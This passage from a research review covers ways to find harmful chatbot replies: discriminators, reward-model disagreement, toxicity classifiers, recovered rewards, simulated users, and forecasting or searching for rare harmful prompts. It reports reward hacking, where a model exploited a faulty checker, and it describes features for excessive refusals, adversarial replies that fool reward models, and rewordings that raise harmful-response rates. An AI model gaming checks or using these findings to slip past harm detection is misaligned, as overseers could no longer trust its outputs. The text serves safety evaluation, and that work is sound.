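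High-scoring nonsense is useful for repairing a scorer even if no dialogue model would say it. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their adversarial replies to a reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary reply marked as better, and retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models could then train against the repaired reward model for two to three times as many steps while still improving on their starting point.

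### Comparing separately trained scorers

Scoring the same reply with several separately trained discriminators can help show why it scored highly. The others should also score it highly if the original score reflects a pattern learned from the training data, but they probably won't if it reflects one network's random starting weights or the order of its training examples.

Bukharin and colleagues tested how well disagreement between reward models predicts the quality of a reply. They trained two reward models with different random seeds on the same data, which a larger reward model had labelled, and used the larger model's score as a stand-in for true quality. On adversarial replies from Adv-RM, disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality, so the replies on which the two models' scores differed most tended to be the worst. Disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in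 quality among these replies. On ordinary replies, the correlation was only −0.05, and disagreement accounted for almost none of the variation.

The −0.70 correlation may overstate the relationship, because Adv-RM had optimised those replies to make the two models disagree. The paper also uses one symbol for both plain disagreement and the weighted difference that the attack maximised, so it isn't entirely clear which one the correlations describe. The contrast still suggests that it is sensible to look for unusually large disagreements and ignore small ones. Bukharin and colleagues kept an adversarial reply only if its disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary replies.

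Applying this to discriminators takes care because the ideal score depends on the imitator. Suppose people give a certain reply once in 100 times, one imitator gives it once in 1,000 times, and another gives it once in 100. The ideal rewards are log 11 (2.40) for the first imitator and log 2 (0.69) for the second. Two discriminators trained with these imitators would disagree even though both were right. To avoid this, one could save one set of imitator replies and train every discriminator on it, each from different starting weights. Scores from pairwise training are also comparable only within a prompt.

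If the discriminators disagreed strongly about the film experiment's random strings, that would suggest a quirk of one discriminator. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because five discriminators trained on the same film lines could all learn to reward question marks and so score the same nonsense highly. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can miss a bad reply if every reward model overrates it. Somebody therefore still has to read the strings that all the discriminators score highly.

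## From a high score to a harmful reply

Someone has to read the high-scoring replies because a reply can resemble the expert data without being harmful, and vice versa. These four replies to the film discriminator's prompts illustrate this.

| | Resembles film dialogue | Does not resemble film dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | "i will kill you." (can score high) | "bleach cures that" (should score low) |
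| **Harmless** | "wondering what?" (can score high) | "? ? ?" (should score low) |

A search for high scores can find the threat, but it also returns lines like "wondering what?", and the score doesn't distinguish them from the threat. The search misses the advice about bleach because film characters hardly ever say such things. Nonsense like "? ? ?" ranks at the top only when the discriminator makes a mistake.

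A medical chatbot once told a test patient to kill themselves. A discriminator trained on transcripts of real doctors would presumably give that reply a very low score, since doctors don't say such things. The safer the expert data, the fewer harmful replies a search for high scores can find. If the data were perfectly safe, a harmful reply could score high only if the discriminator made an error.

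### Offensive language in the expert data

If the expert data contain insults, an insult can rightly score high. The discriminator has then done its job, and the finding concerns the data. Henderson and colleagues ran their detector over three other collections of dialogue besides the film corpus:

| Corpus | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit discussions of politics | 2.38% | 4.50% |
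| Twitter conversations | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Cornell film dialogue | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Ubuntu technical support | 0.01% | 0.13% |

Models can pick up this language. Henderson and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took offline after it posted racial slurs. Tay had learned from material that contained the same slurs.

The measured share depends heavily on the test. *MDIA* (2022), a dialogue collection in 46 languages, used a much cruder one. Its developers ran a list of 100 toxic English phrases through Google's translator and removed every comment containing any of them, which eliminated 22.5% of the dialogues. Part of the gap from Henderson and colleagues' figures may reflect real differences between the corpora, but a phrase list also removes comments that quote an insult to object to it.

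Researchers can check whether the expert data are offensive by running a detector over them, without training any networks. The discriminator adds a comparison with the imitator, which can mislead. For example, the share of offensive replies from HRED, the model trained on the Twitter conversations, depended heavily on how the replies were generated.

Imagine an ideal discriminator that sees only whether a reply is offensive. Using the formula log(1 + p/q), an offensive reply would earn these rewards:

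most probable replies (0.21% offensive): log(1 + 3.63/0.21) = 2.91

random sampling (4.06% offensive): log(1 + 3.63/4.06) = 0.64

An inoffensive reply would score about 0.7 in both cases. Offensive replies would therefore score highest when the imitator almost never produced them, but slightly below average when it produced them 19 times as often. This means the search works best on the imitator that rarely produces offensive replies, where it is least needed.

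### Checking the high-scoring replies for harm

An inspector therefore needs a separate test of harm, usually a classifier trained to detect toxic text. When harmful replies are rare, many of the replies it flags may be harmless.

Suppose 2 of 100 high-scoring replies are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will flag, on average, 1.8 of the 2 harmful replies and 4.9 of the 98 harmless ones, so about 27% of its flags will be correct. If 20 of the 100 replies were harmful, the same classifier would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 4 on average, so about 82% of its flags would be correct.

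Even at 27% the classifier saves work. A person reads about 7 replies instead of 100, and overlooks a harmful one in roughly one batch out of five. The mistake would be to report that 6.7% of the replies are harmful when the true figure is 2%. Someone who knows both error rates can correct for this:

(6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%

The error rates have to be measured on text similar to the text being classified. A classifier tested on social media may do much worse on computer support conversations, where "killing a process" is harmless.

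A second classifier could help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the two would agree in flagging 1.62 harmful replies and 0.245 harmless ones, so 87% of their joint flags would be right. Real classifiers probably share many of their mistakes. *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser, 2024) reviews research that found gender bias and bias against minority groups in toxicity detectors. If two detectors both treat the mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity, their agreement is weak evidence that a reply is harmful.

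They also distinguish three forms of toxicity. Explicit toxicity, such as a slur or a threat, is obvious from the words. Implicit toxicity works through insinuation, without offensive words. In the third form, the harm depends on the conversation. For example, "Yes, you should" is harmless as an answer to "should i call her?" but terrible as an answer to a question about suicide. When replies are as short as those in the film experiment, the harm will often depend on the conversation, so a harm classifier given only the reply would miss it.

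Villate-Castillo and colleagues built a detector that reads the conversation history and combined it with two existing detectors that judge the reply alone. They used the combination as the reward for retraining BlenderBot, a chatbot with 90 million parameters. This reward measures harm directly rather than resemblance to anyone's replies. They tried to provoke the chatbot with 1.5 million comments, and 14.13% drew a toxic reply. The retraining cut toxicity from 24% to 5% on the subset they analysed.

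### A recovered reward that tracks toxicity

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) came closest to showing that a reward inferred from examples can measure harm. They trained two small open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by inverse reinforcement learning.

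The recovered reward is a single linear layer on the original model's internal representation of a text. Training compares a toxic text with a non-toxic one and raises the non-toxic text's reward relative to the other. The loss penalizes wrongly ordered pairs more heavily, with a penalty factor of 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger. The two recovered rewards classified toxic text with accuracies of 84.15% and 88.52%.

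The examples were 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic, from a public dataset called Jigsaw. Training used 1,500 of them. The reward learned toxicity because people had already labelled the comments by toxicity. An imitation discriminator's labels identify only the writer of each reply, so it will learn toxicity only if one writer's replies are more toxic than the other's.

In some runs, the detoxification training barely changed how toxic the model's text was. Joselowitz and colleagues recovered a reward from the 70-million-parameter model in that condition, and it classified every test sentence as non-toxic.

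The headline accuracies also look somewhat high. The appendix's breakdown of results on 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, implies lower figures. The last column of the table below applies the same error rates to a batch in which 2% of replies are harmful.

| Model size | Toxic text caught | Non-toxic text wrongly flagged | Implied accuracy | Correct flags if 2% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
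| 70 million | 50.0% | 0.8% | 74.6% | 56% |
| 410 million | 95.2% | 26.0% | 84.6% | 7% |

The larger model is more accurate on a balanced test, but its flags are far less reliable when harm is rare. The 56% is very rough because the 0.8% behind it represents only two sentences. Still, accuracy on a half-toxic test set is clearly the wrong measure for choosing a harm detector.

The paper's text swaps the mean rewards for toxic and non-toxic sentences, so anyone quoting them should switch them back. For the smaller model, it gives means of 11.06 for toxic sentences and 1.07 for non-toxic ones. For the larger model, it gives 7.10 and −18.63. These figures would mean toxic text earned higher rewards, but the next sentence describes large negative rewards for toxic text, and the paper's worked examples agree with that description. With the order corrected, toxic sentences have a positive mean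 reward of 1.07 on the smaller model, which fits with that model missing half of them.

The worked examples also show how closely the rewards match the meaning of a comment. In one, a commenter demands that someone stop changing a Wikipedia page and ends with an insult. Removing the insult raised the larger model's reward from −8.74 to −2.27, so the polite version still fell on the toxic side. The smaller model's reward hardly changed, from 1.37 to 1.39.

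Many different rewards fitted the data about equally well. Training for 60 rounds produced 60 versions of the reward, and Joselowitz and colleagues compared eight versions from the smaller model, all of which classified well. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others mainly gave high rewards to non-toxic text. They see this as a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. It is a drawback for someone reading the top of a ranking, because two rewards that classify equally well can put different replies there.

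### Successors in 2025 and 2026

The same research group followed up with a Bayesian version. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, replaced the single reward with a probability distribution over rewards. Each possible reward is a weighted sum of a text's features, and at the start every weight has a bell-curve distribution around zero. The evidence consists of pairs of texts, one from a model before detoxification and one from after. For a given set of weights, the probability that the detoxified text is the preferred one is:

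σ(α × [reward of detoxified text − reward of original text])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α is a fixed scale. Bayes' rule then shifts the distribution towards weights that explain the pairs. A wide distribution means many rewards still fit. The team split the pairs into five batches and used the result of each batch as the starting point for the next.

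On Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, choosing by average reward gave the right text in 77.3% of pairs. For helpfulness, the same method was right in 72.9% of pairs.

The width of the distribution could help flag strange high-scoring replies. In one test, the team inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and compared how well different measures detected the affected texts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, while the uncertainty in the reward scored 0.86 to 0.88. A measure like this might have marked the film discriminator's high-scoring random strings as unfamiliar.

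The team also reports a correlation of 0.989 between this uncertainty and a text's distance from the training data. This is less impressive than it sounds because, when a reward is a weighted sum of features, its variance grows with the squares of those features. Unusual texts therefore get a high variance almost automatically.

A narrow distribution over the weights doesn't prove that the reward is correct. Working in five batches made the distribution far narrower than a single round did, yet accuracy on pairs was 75.2% with five batches and 76.0% with one. The weights had settled, but only under the assumption that rewards are weighted sums.

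The narrowing did seem to matter when the team trained a language model on the reward. With the reward from the first batch alone, the model learned to answer toxic prompts with fragments such as "Edit. And". These fragments are not toxic, so a reward that measures only toxicity would not necessarily score them low. Rewards from later batches produced fluent and less toxic text. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar hoped to find both incoherent and toxic replies with one score, but in this experiment a toxicity score rewarded incoherent replies.

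A second follow-up, *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), concentrated on the pairs that the recovered reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. It gave these pairs extra weight and a separate correction term. Language models retrained on the resulting reward wrote toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% with the reward from standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% with the true reward.

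The new method improved more on insults than on threats. On 10,000 human-labelled comments, only the new method was right in 1,001 cases, and only the standard method was right in 457. For insults the counts were 403 and 155, but for threats they were 31 and 24. Threats were rare in the data, although they are among the things an inspector most wants to catch.

The version that found its own difficult pairs, without toxicity labels, classified best. But its reward was further from the true one than that of the standard method it was built on, with a distance of 0.822 against 0.709. The version that used toxicity labels to find its mistakes had a distance of 0.628. (The paper's text gives the unlabelled version the smallest distance, but the results table contradicts this.) Toxicity labels again brought the recovered reward closer to the true one. Even the unlabelled version learned from a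 model trained with a toxicity classifier.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reward hacking. For each prompt, its reward model is given one reply from a model trained on human preferences and four from the model it started as, and learns to pick out the trained model's reply. Its ideal score is a log ratio of probabilities plus a constant for each prompt, as with the pairwise scores of imitation discriminators. In tests against five known reward models, the recovered reward agreed with the true one on 89% to 93% of the replies in the top tenth, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to read high-scoring replies.

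They then split the reward into readable parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a small set of active features. They needed examples of each fault to identify the features responsible for it. They found 22 features for padded answers, including needless caveats and restatements, and 19 for excessive refusals, including stock refusal phrases. On the same scale from chance to perfect, these features detected faulty replies with scores of 0.86 to 0.91.

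Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the step needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples, which limits the method to faults that people can already recognise. All of these systems rely on labels or a classifier to determine which kinds of reply are harmful or otherwise faulty.

### Named criteria instead of one score

If people must say what counts as harmful anyway, they could make harmfulness a named criterion in the score. Wiliński and colleagues did something similar. Their discriminator takes only eight features of a response as input, including its length and ratings from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, which a separate language model assigns. It learns how much each feature helps to distinguish the expert's responses from the imitator's.

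When Wiliński and colleagues froze one such discriminator and trained a model against it, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. This happened because the discriminator had learned to reward length, as its weights showed.

However, the discriminator uses harmlessness as a feature, not as its goal. The expert responses came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, writing for adults or for children, so harmlessness could reasonably count in a response's favour. If the same discriminator were trained on gangster films, it might well learn to count harmlessness against a response. Even with well-behaved expert data, training a model to resemble the expert had different effects from training it to score well on the two ratings. Wiliński and colleagues started from a model that had already copied the expert responses, then trained one version on the discriminator and another directly on the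 average of the two ratings. A judge preferred the first version to the original model 85.8% of the time, and the second version to the original 73.8% of the time. With a different model family the order reversed, at 61.8% and 75.9%.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the discriminator with written criteria. For each prompt, a language model compares several of the teacher's answers with the student's current ones and writes 4 to 12 weighted criteria. It then checks each student answer against every criterion, without being told who wrote the answer. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

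In one example, the problem has no solution because it asks when an odd number is divisible by 2,024. One student answer gets most of the algebra right but lacks the general proof. Another invents a derivation and guesses 337. The answers are graded on five criteria, weighted 5, 5, 4, 5 and 3. The first answer fails only the criterion about odd and even numbers and scores 17/22, or 0.77. The second meets only the criterion of giving a final answer and scores 5/22, or 0.23. A judge that gave each answer a single overall score rated them 0.70 and 0.55.

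The single case only illustrates the idea, but Hong and colleagues also checked the rewards against correct answers on a set of competition problems. The criteria scored 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. A measure of resemblance, the probability that the teacher would have written the same answer, scored 0.35, so answers more like the teacher's were, if anything, more often wrong.

That evidence is from mathematics. The paper also reports small gains on tests of science, health questions and instruction following, but it doesn't test for toxicity. Criteria for harm would be harder to check than an algebraic step, since people disagree about what counts as an insult.

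The method of choosing criteria would also need to change. The criteria come from differences between teacher and student, so if both insult the user equally often, comparing them gives no reason to add a criterion against insults. An inspector would have to add one by hand, along with others such as whether the reply encourages self-harm or gives dangerous medical advice. A reply that failed one of these would at least come with a reason that a person could check against the conversation.

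## Testing a dialogue system without access to its insides

Someone inspecting a commercial chatbot can usually send it prompts and read its replies, but cannot see its weights or probabilities. A discriminator could still help in three ways, depending on whose words it scores.

| Design | What the inspector collects | What the discriminator scores | What a flagged reply proves |
|---|---|---|---|
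| Scoring the target | Human conversation and the target's replies | The target's replies | The target gave this reply |
| Imitating the target | The target's replies, as expert data | The imitator's replies or random strings | Nothing about the target until the target gives a similar reply |
| Simulating the users | Conversations with real users | The simulated users' messages | The target gave this reply to a simulated user |

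Kasmanoff and Zalkikar suggest two designs, scoring the target system (in their code repository) and imitating it (in their paper's conclusion), but they tried neither. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of either design on a current large language model. *DIAL* simulates the users, and its developers tested it on a working chatbot.

### Scoring the target's own replies

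The repository's plan is to send prompts to public chatbots and score their replies with the discriminator. The replies come from the chatbots themselves, so the chatbots can certainly produce them, but it is unclear what the scores mean.

The film discriminator learned to distinguish film lines from the output of one small imitator, and a current chatbot's replies don't resemble either. A chatbot might answer "i was just wondering" with "Of course! What would you like to know?", which is longer than any reply in the training data. The discriminator's score for that answer would depend on how the network extrapolates.

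Retraining the discriminator with the target's replies instead of the imitator's would fix this. The ideal reward would then compare how often people and the target give each reply, but this can favour the wrong replies, as in the four-reply example. An insult that people use more often than the target does would score highly. A polite refusal that the target gives one time in 100 and people give one time in 10,000 would score only 0.01.

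Many of the differences will be unrelated to harm. Damani and colleagues warn that a discriminator given raw text can rely on word choice, formatting and length. For example, the lowest-scoring replies might just be the ones with the most bullet points.

Wiliński and colleagues ran a test close to this design, but their expert replies came from GPT-5.1 rather than people. Their discriminators learned to separate these replies from those of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model. A random GPT-5.1 reply outscored a random GPT-OSS-20B reply 83% of the time when the audience was adults and 91% of the time when it was children. The discriminators then picked the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B replies to each prompt. A judge preferred the pick to another of the 16 in only 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. The figure for adults was 54%, which is consistent with chance.

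Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 replies were too alike for choosing among them to matter much. An inspector would face the same difficulty when ranking replies from a single system. Their test also measured quality, not harm.

Comparing replies with good examples can still expose some misbehaviour. Damani and colleagues trained a model on a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty checker, and the model learned to exploit the fault when the checker supplied the only reward. Making the reward also depend on resemblance to example solutions almost eliminated the cheating and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. An inspector using this approach would read the lowest-scoring replies and would need expert data free of the misbehaviour. The target would also have to misbehave often enough for the discriminator to learn the difference.

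### Imitating the target

In their conclusion, Kasmanoff and Zalkikar propose studying dialogue written by large models such as GPT-3. They say this requires replacing only the policy model and the matching encoder in the discriminator. Outsiders cannot access a closed system's encoder, but an imitator trained on the system's replies would provide one. An inspector would therefore collect the target's replies, train an imitator and a discriminator on them, and look for harmful strings that the discriminator scores highly.

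The training is feasible today. Chi and colleagues trained both the student and the discriminator from GPT-5-Chat's text alone, though they used the discriminator to improve their students, not to look for harmful replies.

A high score means that a string looks more like the target's writing than the imitator's, but the target might still never write it. The only way to find out is to send the target the prompt. One harmful reply shows that the target can do the harm, but if 1,000 attempts produce none, the true rate for that prompt could still be as high as about 0.3% (at the 95% confidence level). The inspector should also accept any reply that does the same harm, because the target could give the same bad advice in thousands of wordings.

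The wording of the prompt matters too. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million, but it rose to 28% with the most effective rewording. An inspector who tries only the original wording could therefore reject a correct hypothesis.

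The imitator's own replies would at least be more fluent probes than random strings, but any harm found may come from the imitator rather than the system being tested. Jahan and Sun (2025) found in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* that an imitator trained only on a medical model's harmless replies responded unsafely to 86% of test prompts, compared with 66% for the medical model itself.

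An imitator can also be more or less varied than its target, depending on how it learned. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) analyses this in a toy model of language. Behavioural cloning minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises the imitator for giving low probability to things the target says. In the toy model, the imitator's entropy ends up equal to the target's plus whatever divergence remains:

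imitator's entropy = target's entropy + remaining divergence

If the target's entropy is 2.0 and the remaining divergence is 0.3, the imitator's entropy is 2.3. The extra variety includes replies that the target rarely or never gives, so an inspector would get false leads. Minimising the reverse divergence, which penalises the imitator for giving replies the target would not give, makes the imitator less varied than the target, so it may leave out the behaviour the inspector is looking for. Once the target becomes too difficult to copy, however, the imitator's entropy suddenly rises.

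Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal either problem. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student model can match its teacher's headline score while losing other abilities that made the teacher reliable. An imitator could presumably lose the teacher's faults in the same way.

### One harmful reply in 10,000

Suppose that one in every 10,000 of the target's replies is harmful. The chance that a sample of n replies contains none is:

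(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n/10,000)

An imitator trained on 8,000 replies, roughly the number of pairs in the first stage of the film experiment, would have about a 45% chance of never seeing the behaviour.

A sample of 200,000, the size that Chi and colleagues used, would contain about 20 harmful replies, or 0.01% of the training data. An imitator may fail to learn behaviour this rare from its teacher. If it produced harmful replies at a tenth of the teacher's rate, the inspector would need about 100,000 draws from it to see one.

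But the inspector already has the 20 harmful replies, because they are in the training data. A harm classifier that catches 90% of harmful replies would find about 18 of them without any imitator. The inspector would also have to read the harmless replies it flags, about 10,000 at a false-alarm rate of 5% or about 200 at 0.1%.

The imitator is worth training only if it produces harmful replies that the target would also give but that are missing from the sample. Its one practical advantage is that the inspector can draw unlimited replies from it and see its probabilities. The inspector can then measure the imitator's rate of harm very precisely, but the target's rate may be quite different.

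### Simulated users

*DIAL* comes mainly from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health support chatbot called Ash. The developers wanted to find the chatbot's failures without exposing people to them, so they trained a model to play the user.

The user simulator starts from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and is trained by behavioural cloning on up to 160,000 real sessions. It writes the user's next message from the conversation so far, a user profile, summaries of that user's earlier sessions, and a summary of the real session it is recreating.

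The discriminator is a smaller Llama model. After each user message, it estimates the probability p that the session is real. The reward for message t is the resulting change in the log-odds:

r_t = log[p_t / (1 − p_t)] − log[p_(t−1) / (1 − p_(t−1))]

If a message lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, its reward is −1.39. An alternative that raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 gets a reward of 0.41. Log-odds give a larger reward for the same increase in probability at high confidence, where increases are harder to achieve. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 gives a reward of 2.40, while going from 0.50 to 0.59 gives 0.36.

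The developers kept only the pairs of original and alternative messages in which the better message had a positive reward and the worse one a negative reward. They trained the simulator on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. Each round used a new discriminator, trained only on real sessions and the latest simulator's sessions. Ma and colleagues instead kept old replies to steady their discriminator. *DIAL* can probably do without them because its simulator trains on a fixed set of pairs, not on a score that keeps changing.

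Three rounds made the simulated users harder to recognise. Four team members compared 100 pairs of real and simulated sessions for each simulator. They picked the real session 67% of the time when the simulator had only been cloned, and 55% after three rounds. The discriminators were still better than the team members at telling the sessions apart. After ten turns, the correlation between the discriminator's predictions and the true labels fell from 0.80 to 0.34, where zero would mean guessing.

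Realistic simulated users are only useful here if they bring out the same failures as real users. To test this, the developers had the simulators talk to 14 chatbots. GPT-5 then checked the chatbots' messages for more than 35 kinds of problem, from repetitive questions to ignoring the protocol for a user in crisis. The table compares the results with real sessions. The last column measures how far the mix of problems differs from the mix in real sessions, with zero being a perfect match.

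| Simulated user | Correlation with real failure rates | Difference in the mix of problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, instructions only | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, cloned | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After one round of *DIAL* | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| After two rounds | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| After three rounds | 0.78 | 0.15 |

Models given only instructions played users who were too agreeable. The users GPT-4o played, for instance, were almost never aggressive towards the chatbot. Chatbots made fewer mistakes with such users, so a company that relied on these simulated users would overestimate how well its product works.

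The increase in correlation from 0.53 to 0.82 is promising but uncertain, because it is based on 14 chatbots. The standard 95% confidence intervals are about 0 to 0.83 for the lower correlation and about 0.5 to 0.94 for the higher one.

GPT-5's labels are also unreliable. It flagged 93 problems in 100 real sessions, and a human annotator agreed with only 45% of them, though GPT-5 missed 14% of the problems the annotator found. GPT-5 labelled both the real and the simulated sessions, so part of the correlation may come from harmless messages it wrongly flagged in both.

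The developers also checked whether simulation could predict the result of a real product test. They had retrained three chatbots to make fewer mistakes, but the retraining failed.

| Chatbot | Simulated failure rate, before and after | Real failure rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.65%, 3.25% | 2.71%, 3.56% |
| B | 2.42%, 2.87% | 2.32%, 2.64% |
| C | 1.78%, 2.13% | 1.54%, 1.42% |

The paper says that simulated and real results moved in the same direction for all three chatbots, but the results for chatbot C moved in opposite directions. The real changes for B and C were both small enough to be chance. The test also used the cloned simulator, which had no adversarial training. It therefore gives some support for simulated users in general, but no evidence that the discriminator helps.

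When a simulated user draws out a harmful reply, the reply is a real output of the target, but a real person might not have written the messages that led to it. The discriminator assesses whether a person would have written them, and a human reader can also judge this from the conversation.

Rare harm remains a problem. These chatbots failed in roughly 1.5% to 3.5% of their messages, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 messages is at least 150 times rarer. Both measures of agreement mostly reflect common failures. The simulator could fail to reproduce rare kinds of user, such as people in crisis, just as an imitator of the target could miss rare replies. Because the simulator works from summaries of real sessions, it is also unlikely to cover situations that no user has yet brought to the chatbot.

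Slingshot AI had its own users' conversations, with their consent, but an outside inspector with only black-box access to another company's chatbot has no such records. The inspector could use public collections of chatbot conversations instead, but the users in them may behave differently from that chatbot's users.

### Asking the target directly

The obvious alternative is to send the target many prompts and run a harm classifier over its replies. Suppose the budget is 10,000 queries and one reply in 10,000 is harmful. The sample has a 63% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. If the classifier catches 90% of harmful replies, the chance of flagging at least one falls to 59%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would also flag about 500 harmless replies.

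An inspector could instead read the 500 replies that a discriminator scores highest. If the score is unrelated to harm, the chance of finding a harmful reply among them is about 5%. To match the classifier, the discriminator would have to put 90% of harmful replies in the top 5% of its ranking. Nothing published suggests that a discriminator trained on human conversation can do this.

Imitating the target does even worse with a limit of 10,000 queries, because all 10,000 replies would go into training and confirming each flagged string would take more queries. Simulated users do better, because they supply realistic prompts and can be combined with a harm classifier. But each query covers only one turn of a conversation, so 10,000 queries would produce only 1,000 conversations of ten turns.

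Testers who sample responses directly still have to choose between trying many prompts and repeating a few. A model whose most likely response is safe may still respond harmfully when sampled repeatedly, as Angell and colleagues found by sampling 10,000 responses per request. Repetition can also change how models rank. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples it responded harmfully to more.

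That experiment took over 3 million responses per model. The more efficient method, which samples responses from an unsafe version of the target, requires changing the target's internal activations, so it doesn't work on a closed system. Angell and colleagues suggest that future methods might need only the output probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's response, but many commercial systems don't provide that access.

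Forecasting can also reduce the number of queries needed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test prompt's probability of producing a harmful response, then extrapolate from the ten highest. They find that the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

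For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If the pattern continues with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 would have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2%) and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7%). A test with 1,000 prompts could therefore be used to predict a danger that probably wouldn't appear during the test.

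Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. In most of their experiments, they read the probabilities directly from the model. A smaller experiment needed only text, but it took at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. Its predictions of whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. Jones and colleagues also assume that future users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, which people trying to misuse the system may not do.

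### Searching for harmful prompts

In automated search, another language model typically writes test prompts, or an optimiser repeatedly changes a prompt to make a harmful response more likely. This can find failures that random sampling would almost never reach, and some versions need only the text that the target model produces.

An inspector who finds a failure by searching still doesn't know how often it happens in ordinary use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes this point and adds that results from one search method may not transfer to another. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and that it can miss real ones by changing the wrong part of the prompt or getting stuck.

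Forecasts can help testers decide how to use a search budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a strong model that writes better test prompts and a weaker one that writes 10 to 100 times as many on the same budget. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing whichever option was better more often. When one option was over 100 times better, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

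A discriminator like *DIAL*'s could score the prompts a search finds by how closely they resemble real users' messages. The inspector could then start with the most realistic prompts and leave until later the failures that are too rare to matter. The inspector would need to check the scores against real conversations, because a search that produces strange prompts will also produce some that the discriminator wrongly scores as realistic.
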